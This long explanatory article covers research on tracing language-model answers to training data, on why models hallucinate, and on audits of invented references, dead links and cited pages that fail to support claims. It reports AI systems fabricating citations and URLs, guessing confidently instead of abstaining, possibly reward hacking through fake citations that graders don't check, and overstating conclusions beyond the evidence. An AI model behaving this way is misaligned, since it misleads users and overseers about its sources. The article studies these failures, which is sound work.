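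Retraining the largest models still takes too much computation. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed for the estimates, but its retraining checks use GPT-2, a model from 2019. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues adjust the model towards and away from an answer it has written, then see which training documents it predicts better or worse. Their method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem".

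### Searching for the same words

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that it searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds. The search is this fast because the institute has indexed every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary orders words. Starting from each word of the answer, the software finds the longest stretch that also occurs in the data. It drops stretches that lie inside longer ones, keeps those that are long or contain unusual words, and shows up to ten documents for each.

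In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an answer about Celine Dion produces matches such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". A user can open the document containing a match and often find the address of the original web page, which is useful for checking a fact and doesn't require an influence score.

But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a competition problem, and its calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared word for word in the training data. Anyone using standard notation would write the same line, so the match can't show whether the model copied it or worked it out.

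They also say that a match isn't supporting evidence. The words "the capital of Uganda is Entebbe" would match a page containing the sentence "It is a myth that the capital of Uganda is Entebbe."

Failing to find a match doesn't prove much either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. Every new name interrupted the match. In longer passages, only short, common fragments still matched, and the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace would presumably miss a paraphrase for the same reason.

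### Training a model to name its sources

The alternative is to change training so that the model learns where facts come from. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from surnames, such as bro-goo-aus-joh. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, used half of them to teach it to give a document's identifier when answering a question, and tested it on the other half.

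When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of the document, the model did badly, probably because it had linked the identifier to the whole text rather than to each fact. It did better when it had to write out the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

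Each fact in that experiment came from exactly one document, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia, scientific papers, ordinary web pages and newly written documents, with titles as identifiers. Putting the title at the end of each document achieved little here, and only 2.4% of citations were correct on questions about the scientific papers. They therefore generated practice questions that led from titles to facts and from facts to titles, adding up to about seven times as much text as the original documents. After this training, between 24% and 33% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct, depending on the set of questions.

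That is a real improvement, but most of the citations were still wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without the special training, scored 23% for its citations on the Wikipedia questions and 0% on the scientific papers, even though its answers about the papers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy. Huang and colleagues point out that Wikipedia titles are easy to guess because they usually name the subject.

Even when a model gives a correct title, it may not have learned the answer from that article. The model had probably learned much of Wikipedia before Huang and colleagues began attaching titles to the text. It could have learned Uganda's capital from a travel site and only later learned to associate that fact with the article "Kampala".

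### What an ordinary user can try

OLMoTrace is the most accessible of these methods. When Liu and colleagues published it, anyone could use it with three OLMo models on the institute's Playground website. Any company with its model's full training data could offer the same kind of tool, but users can't build one themselves while the data stays secret.

Chang and colleagues provide a web viewer that shows influence scores for a fixed set of examples. Computing scores for a new answer requires the model's parameters, its training data and a lot of hardware. The index for Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model filled 87 terabytes. Khalifa and colleagues have released their code, as have Huang and colleagues, which helps researchers who want to train their own model.

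Someone using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini doesn't have the model's parameters or training data, so they can't run any of these methods on an answer the model gives from memory. They can instead ask the assistant to search the web, which may well find good evidence for the answer but won't show where the model learned it.

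## References to works that do not exist

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek gave a thesis on algebraic methods from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one on learning and playing games from MIT in 2007. None searched the web. The dissertation is actually titled *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, and Kalai wrote it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

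All three titles suit a researcher in Kalai's field, as one would expect from systems trained to predict likely text. It's less obvious why the models gave a title at all instead of answering "I don't know". Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. One explanation is that some facts appear very rarely in the training data, and another is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

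### Facts that appear only once

A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet gone through post-training, the stage in which developers turn it into an assistant. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a base model must hallucinate at a certain rate if it is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in the paper's sense, if statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in ordinary text.

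The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from other facts. Suppose the training data contains ten statements about birthdays, with four about Ann's, three about Ben's, and one each about Carla's, David's and Eve's. Three of the ten statements give a birthday that appears only once. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, this share estimates how much is missing from the data, so about 30% of further statements from the same source should give birthdays that the model hasn't seen.

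A calibrated model therefore has to assign about 30% of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data, but that data doesn't show which of them are true. For each person, 364 dates are wrong and one is right, so almost all of that 30% goes to false birthdays. A model that never produced a new birthday would avoid these errors, but it would be badly calibrated because new birthdays appear in 30% of the text.

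Ten statements are far too few for a proof. For large amounts of data, and on some assumptions about the facts, Kalai and Vempala show that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.7 percentage points. The term before it is small only if falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. For statements that give only a person's birthday, that term is 300/364, or 82%, which makes the bound useless. The bound works better for statements about who ate what for lunch, where and on which day, because there are many more ways to get them wrong.

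Kalai and colleagues (2025) proved a version that works for birthdays and allows for models that sometimes answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model with a billion training examples, the exact lower bound is 18.9%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds that models rarely hallucinate on country capitals, because all of them appear repeatedly in the training data. A model is therefore unlikely to get Uganda's capital, Kampala, wrong, but it may still cite a book that does not exist to support the answer.

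The newer proof rests on the idea that a model can't reliably avoid producing false statements if it can't recognize them. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They imagine testing the classifier on half valid statements and half random errors. The model's error rate must be at least about twice the classifier's.

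Suppose a model has never seen Eve's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. The right date makes up half the mixture, so the classifier is wrong half the time. Doubling that gives about 100%, close to the model's actual error rate of 364 in 365.

Kalai and Vempala point out that none of this explains invented references very well. Authors want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites will usually appear on a CV, a university page and several indexes. If nearly every reference appears more than once in the training data, the floor for invented references is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala make an exception for very recent publications. They suggest that models may invent other references because of limited capacity, since the same parameters also have to encode everything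 else the model learns.

The proof also relies on fairly strong assumptions. Its simplest form assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and, on average, equally likely to come up. Without the second assumption, one of the correction terms grows with the size of the training data, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound becomes vacuous once the data is large enough. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, explored whether the bound could yield precise coefficients, but these varied widely between models and datasets. They therefore treat the link between rare facts, calibration and hallucination as qualitative.

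More importantly, an assistant doesn't have to be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. In *Why language models hallucinate*, its web summary of the research, OpenAI also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Post-training could in principle teach assistants to do so, so the question is why they still make things up.

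### Grading that rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses at all 40 and gets four right. The second model scores 64 points and the first scores 60, even though the second also gave 36 false answers.

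On SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores help hallucination persist, since developers use them to choose data, training methods and finished models.

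They propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the question itself should state. Let t be the confidence above which the model ought to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average if it answers, so it does better to decline. At 80%, it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. The table gives the expected score for other cases.

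| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, even a model that is only 30% sure should guess.

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers they tried. This shows that judging models by accuracy alone can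 discourage a useful fix, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from grading.

The incentive to guess is also weaker for references than for exam questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that it is strongest in multiple choice, where even a blind guess has some chance of being right. In an open question, guessing raises the score only if the model has some idea of the answer. A made-up book title almost never matches a real book, so it would score nothing, the same as "I don't know", unless the grader didn't look it up.

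During post-training, people or other models commonly compare answers, and the training favors the ones they prefer. These graders often don't look up citations, and a fake citation is as impressive as a real one to anyone who doesn't check. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this explanation for fake citations with 900 questions on case law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. The main analysis covered twelve models with public parameters, some of them base models and others at later stages of post-training.

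Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Some of that rise may only reflect base models offering fewer references. The effect of asking for citations is more telling, because it increased fabrication in the post-trained models but reduced it in the three base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without labels showing which citations were real. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

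However, Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where fabricating was most tempting, and this didn't happen. Another, more mundane explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so they supply citations when someone asks for them. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward causes fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

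The proposed penalty for wrong answers can't stop a model that is 95% sure of a false title, and current models seem overconfident. The four models in the *Nature* paper abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but Kalai and colleagues found that at penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models may not respond to the penalty at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The option to abstain therefore changed the models' behavior, while the threshold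 had little effect. A developer who saw only the rise to 91% could easily have concluded that the models were following the threshold.

### Counting invented references

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, trace systematic measurements of made-up references back to 2023, the year a lawyer submitted invented precedents in a well-known New York case. That year, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for references on 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. People still quote these figures, but both models are long out of date.

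The largest recent count is by Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*. They asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Their software searched for each title in scholarly databases and then on the web, and accepted the reference if it found a title more than 90% similar. Of 331,809 references, about half failed this check. The failure rate ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

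The researchers checked 400 of the failures by hand and found that 392 were correct rejections, so the software seldom rejected a real paper. But it compared only titles, so a reference with a real title and the wrong authors would still pass. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Xu and colleagues present their rates as a controlled baseline and warn against reading them as estimates of everyday use. A person writing an article usually wants a reference for a particular claim, whereas the researchers asked for a fixed number of references. A model that can produce only eight suitable papers when told to list thirty must either make up the rest or give a shorter list. The fixed number can't fully explain the made-up references, though, because asking for shorter lists didn't consistently lower the rate.

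Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, varied how strictly the prompt demanded citations. They had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents, and checked the references against three scholarly databases. Stricter demands were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. With no such demands, the systems more often made claims without support. The sample is small, but the result fits Naboulsi's much larger experiment. Insisting on sources to make an answer more reliable may therefore produce some of the fake references.

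### Why the rates differ so much

A fabrication rate depends heavily on what the researchers ask for. Some of Naboulsi's questions had no correct citation, so any citation a model gave for them was false. Xu and colleagues asked about whole fields, each with plenty of real papers.

The rate of made-up references varies by topic because models do better on works that the training data mentions often. In *GhostCite*, the average rate was 29% for research on computers and language but 80% for digital libraries. Even DeepSeek's model, the best overall, ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a catch-all category. The real papers that came up repeatedly were famous ones, such as "U-Net" in computer vision. Rao and colleagues report a similar pattern in a 2025 study of mental health research. A model made up 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on binge eating and body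 dysmorphic disorder.

The mix of topics in a test can change the overall rate of invented references even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model invents 5% of its references on well-known subjects and 60% on obscure ones. A test with nine well-known subjects for every obscure one would give a rate of 10.5%. With equal numbers of each, the rate would be 32.5%.

The date of the cited work also has a strong effect. Of the references Xu and colleagues collected, 28% of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Training for most of the models ended too early to include many papers from 2025. The trend also fits Kalai and Vempala's exception for new publications, which haven't had time to appear in many places.

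Xu and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they turned on web search and asked the models to reason step by step, even though search should help most of all, since a model with a real paper in its context has no need to invent one. They don't establish why. A model with a search tool may not use it, or may search and still write its references from memory. Kalai and colleagues add that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing when a search fails to find a clear answer.

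### Web addresses that lead nowhere

Assistants that search the web mostly cite pages by their addresses, which are easier to test than book titles. Rao and colleagues had software request each address and sorted the results into three classes:

- live, if the page loaded or the site merely refused automated visitors
- stale, if the page failed to load but the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had a copy from some earlier date
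- hallucinated, if the page failed to load and the archive had never saved a copy

Rao and colleagues used two sets of addresses. One came from answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. They say this set has 53,090 addresses, but the ten systems whose results they report account for only 23,269. Two of these systems are deep research agents, and the other eight are models that run a single search before answering. The table shows six of the ten.

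| System | Addresses | Failed to load | Stale | Never archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Google's deep research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

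Across all ten systems, Rao and colleagues judged between 3% and 13% of the addresses to be hallucinated. These rates are far below those for references from memory, but still high for systems that are supposed to cite pages they have just found.

The stale links are reassuring in one way, because a model that cites a dead page with an archived copy probably found it through a slightly outdated search index. Four OpenAI models, including the two in the table, had no stale links, so the archive had never saved any of the dead links they gave. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote addresses without basing them on search results, but they can't confirm this from outside. The evidence is also limited, with roughly 110 dead links across the four models.

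The two agents had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight single-search models. Rao and colleagues conclude that agents are worse, but Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, so the combined rate mostly reflects that agent. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than that of every single-search model except the two from Anthropic. The results are consistent with the idea that an agent can make errors over many steps of searching and writing, perhaps by blending the addresses of several pages into a new one, but they don't show that agents in general do this.

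The number of links matters to a reader as much as the rate. Google's agent gave about 113 addresses per question, so a typical report would have contained about 15 that the archive had never saved. The figure is between one and two for OpenAI's agent and less than one for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a single search. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier. The problem seems fairly easy to reduce, because dead links fell below 1% when Rao and colleagues let three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the addresses they gave.

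The second set contains 168,021 addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which answered 2,177 expert questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% failed to load, and the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues took these addresses from the companies' records of each search. OpenAI's record lists the pages a model consulted, often more than it cites, so some of these dead links may never have appeared in an answer.

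A missing archive copy doesn't prove that a page never existed. If a small Ugandan council took down a page about Kampala that the Wayback Machine had never saved, Rao and colleagues' method would count a citation to it as hallucinated. The archive also covers some languages and parts of the web better than others, which could affect the results for the questions in Chinese.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still call their rates lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages that refused automated visits as failures. However, when they opened 383 such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live or merely blocked, so few of them can have invented addresses. Invented addresses could still be missed in other ways, for example because some websites redirect unknown addresses to the home page, which makes them look live. It therefore seems safer to treat the 3% to 13% as estimates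 that could be too high or too low.

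## Real sources that do not support the claim

Most of the web addresses that Rao and colleagues tested led to a live page, but a reader still has to check whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. In recent audits of leading systems, the share of claims supported by their cited pages ranged from about 40% to 89%, though much of the difference comes from how the auditors counted.

### Measuring support

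A source supports a claim only if a reader can conclude the whole claim, including its numbers, scope and degree of certainty, from that source alone. A supported claim can still be false, like the old handbook's claim about Entebbe.

Suppose an assistant describes Kampala in four bullet points with six links. The last two statements in the table share a bullet point, which ends with the link to page F.

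| Statement | Links | Relevant content of the linked pages |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda. | A | A: Kampala is the capital of Uganda. |
| It replaced Entebbe as the capital in 1962. | B, C | B: Kampala has been the capital since 1962. C: Entebbe was the capital until independence. |
| It lies near Lake Victoria. | D, E | D: Kampala is close to Lake Victoria. E: a list of hotels near Makerere University in Kampala. |
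| It is home to Makerere University. | none | |
| It is the largest city in East Africa. | F | F: Kampala is the largest city in Uganda. |

Researchers usually measure support with two numbers:

citation recall = statements that their linked pages fully support ÷ all statements

citation precision = links that help to support their statement ÷ all links

For recall, the pages linked to a statement count together, and a statement without a link fails. The first three statements about Kampala pass, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. For precision, a link counts if its page supports the statement alone, or if the statement would not be fully supported without it. Pages B and C both count because each supplies half of what the statement needs. The hotel list does not support the claim about the lake, and page F covers only Uganda, so neither link counts and precision is 4/6, or 67%.

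An assistant can raise recall at the expense of precision, or the reverse. If it linked every statement to all six pages, recall would rise to 80%, because the hotel list mentions Makerere University, but precision would fall sharply. If it gave only one link, to page A, precision would be perfect, but every other statement would have no source.

### How a real page can fail a claim

A cited page may contradict the claim or not mention it. It may also support only part of the claim or a weaker version of it. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, collected real cases with the BBC and included them in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025).

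In May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Pope Francis was the current head of the Catholic Church. The page it cited correctly stated that Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. A reader could have spotted the contradiction by reading one sentence of the page.

It takes longer to establish that a source doesn't mention a claim at all. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave precise figures that appeared in neither of the two sources it cited. Someone had to go through both sources to be sure the figures were missing.

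A source often supports only part of a sentence that makes several points. ChatGPT told Yle that one of its reporters had described how the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán restricted media freedom and weakened the independence of the courts, but the cited article didn't discuss the courts' independence. A grader who judges whole sentences would fail this one, while a grader who splits it into two claims could pass the part about the media.

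When an answer overstates its source, the error is easy to miss because the source contains nearly the same words. ChatGPT told the BBC that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", but that was the figure for the UK alone. Perplexity said that surrogacy was banned in Czechia, where the law neither permits nor forbids it.

Some wrong answers are supported by the sources they cite. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that Sweden had not yet joined NATO, and it accurately cited a CBC story from 2023. The story was out of date because Sweden had joined in 2024.

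### What the audits found

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found significant sourcing problems in 31% of 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants 30 news questions, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, and then rated the answers. Gemini accounted for much of the problem, with a rate of 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

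Besides unsupported claims, these figures include answers with no sources and answers that credited a broadcaster without linking to it. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged false credits. In one answer for the German broadcaster DW, for example, Gemini repeatedly credited "DW and other sources" but used no DW source. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since the same report calls on regulators to act. The companies have since replaced all of these models.

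Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a version of Gemini writes above the search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, a different team from the one behind *GhostCite*) audited them in March and April 2026. The researchers entered 55,393 trending searches, and Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them. A language model split the overviews into single factual claims, compared each claim with the text of the pages that the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels. In total, it labelled 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

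| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree with each other | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page gives 2023) | 1.4% |
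| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a loop around it, without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as failures, and 11.0% of the claims received one of them. It was much more common for the cited sources not to mention a claim than to contradict it. About 42% of the overviews had no failures, and fewer than 3% had failures in most of their claims.

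Two people then labeled 100 of these claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. In the other two cases, the model had rated the support too highly. However, only 20 of the checked claims came from the almost 83,000 labeled "clear". If one in twenty of those 83,000 actually lacked support, the failure rate would rise by about four percentage points.

Other problems inflate the failure rate. The software didn't read pages on social platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, and about half of the failed claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the failure rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather searches also did badly because the temperatures on a forecast page had often changed by the time the software read it.

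In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from the same product with medical questions. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. They used HallOumi, a small language model that compares statements with documents, to check 12,175 of the 24,060 statements in the overviews. Most of the others had no link or made no factual claim. HallOumi rated 47.1% of the checked statements as supported by the cited pages. One that failed was advice to a parent to keep a child with a bumped head awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

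HallOumi turned out to be a strict judge. When people checked 100 of the statements, they considered 67 supported, and HallOumi had accepted only 51 of those. Its sensitivity, or the share of supported statements that it accepts, was therefore 76.1%. Its specificity, or the share of unsupported statements that it rejects, was 90.9%, since it had rejected 30 of the other 33. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for these errors with a formula from medical screening:

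corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With their numbers, this is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. Because the error rates come from only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

The correction doesn't account for pages the software couldn't read. If one of a statement's two pages failed to load, the statement counted as supported if the other page backed it and was left out of the count otherwise. This rule biases the rate upward. The uncorrected rate of 47.1% would be 38.8% if none of the 2,618 omitted statements were supported, and 56.5% if all of them were.

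Agnoli and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each medical question. They found no relationship between how well an overview's links supported it and how accurate and complete it was by those criteria.

Deep research agents give readers many more links to check. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents. They work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that advises companies on using AI, so they have some commercial interest in the subject. For each link, software checked whether the page opened, and a model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

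For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The facts checked out much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who clicks on a link and skims the page will therefore usually be reassured, often wrongly. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 research questions, but each model may have been tested on only 30, because the share of questions for which it produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth.

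They also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. With a limit of 2 calls, about 80% of the facts checked out for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With a limit of 150, the figure was 17% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for Claude. Onweller and colleagues think the cause is information overload, where the models find relevant pages but mix up which information came from which page. But the decline was uneven. GPT-5.4's figure fell 33 percentage points between 2 and 10 calls, changed fairly little up to 100, and then fell another 20 points at 150.

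### Why the figures differ

Each audit would give the Kampala answer a different score, even with a judge that made no mistakes.

| Method | What it counts | Pages that can support it | Result for the Kampala answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | Each statement | All pages linked to the statement, taken together | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Xu and colleagues | Each claim | Any page cited anywhere in the answer | 4 of 5 (80%) |
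| Agnoli and colleagues | Each bullet point or paragraph with a link | The pages linked there, one at a time | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Onweller and colleagues | Each pairing of a sentence with a link | That page only | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| EBU | The whole answer | Any source the answer gives | Probably a failure |

Xu and colleagues' method passes the statement about Makerere University because the hotel list mentions it, even though the answer cites that list for something else. Agnoli and colleagues' method fails the statement about Entebbe because neither page B nor page C is enough to support it alone. The journalists could count a whole answer as a failure for a single serious error, so longer answers had more chances to fail.

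The 29% is so low partly because of a rule about sentences without links. Onweller and colleagues apply a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no link of their own. This is a reasonable guess, since people often put one footnote at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. But if the link to page F was meant to support only the sentence about East Africa, the rule counts one bad link as two failures. In a longer passage, a link that supports its own sentence could still be counted as failing several times.

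This rule might also explain some of the decline with more searches. If models that search more write longer passages between links, each link has to cover more sentences. Onweller and colleagues' results don't distinguish this explanation from information overload.

The results also depend on how much text the judge reads. For the topic check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't specify whether the fact check used the full page. If it used the same cut, any fact that appears only further down a long page would count as missing.

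The two audits of Google's overviews are the hardest to reconcile. Xu and colleagues' audit of health searches found support for 94.8% of claims, while Agnoli and colleagues' audit found support for 47.1% of medical statements before correction. Stricter judging explains only part of this gap. If 94.8% of the medical statements really had support, a judge with HallOumi's error rates would still have accepted about 73% of them, rather than 47.1%.

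Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder. That probably explains part of the gap, since trending searches are mostly short and HealthBench questions average 44 words. But when they counted only short questions without follow-ups, the uncorrected rate rose only to 49.9%. Much of the remaining gap may come from the rule about which pages count, and running both methods on the same overviews would show how much. The stricter rule is closer to what happens when a person clicks the link beside a claim, since evidence on one of the other seven pages doesn't help them much.

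### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

All of these audits check facts more or less one at a time, but a research report can get each fact right and still draw too strong a conclusion from them. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They define a smoothed claim as a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, at least some of which support part of it, that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

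One report in the study described a way for institutions to train a shared model without pooling their data. It concluded that the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the documents, the method reduces that problem and the privacy risk but eliminates neither. Another report discussed three techniques for making models cheaper to run. Each had worked in some settings, but none of the documents had tested the report's conclusion that all three together would keep a very large model fast.

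The method for measuring smoothing uses language models at every step:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually between four and eight, with any hedges that the report attached to them.
2. Two agents go through every document that the report cites. One looks for evidence that supports the conclusion, and the other looks for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. Another model groups the evidence by topic, so that findings about cost, for example, are side by side whichever way they point.
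4. GPT-5 compares the conclusion with the grouped evidence and decides how much it would have to change to be faithful.

A score of 1 means the conclusion can stay as it is, and 2 means it needs a caveat. A score of 3 means its scope or certainty has to change, although its main direction stays the same. A score of 4 means it needs to become much narrower or openly mixed, and 5 means it needs replacing. The skeptical agent is the important addition because a check that only looks for support would pass a conclusion that six studies support and six others contradict.

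The table shows results for the largest of their four question sets, which has 65 questions about AI research. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents, and the others are commercial.

| System | Documents per report | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 9.9 | 27% | 2% |
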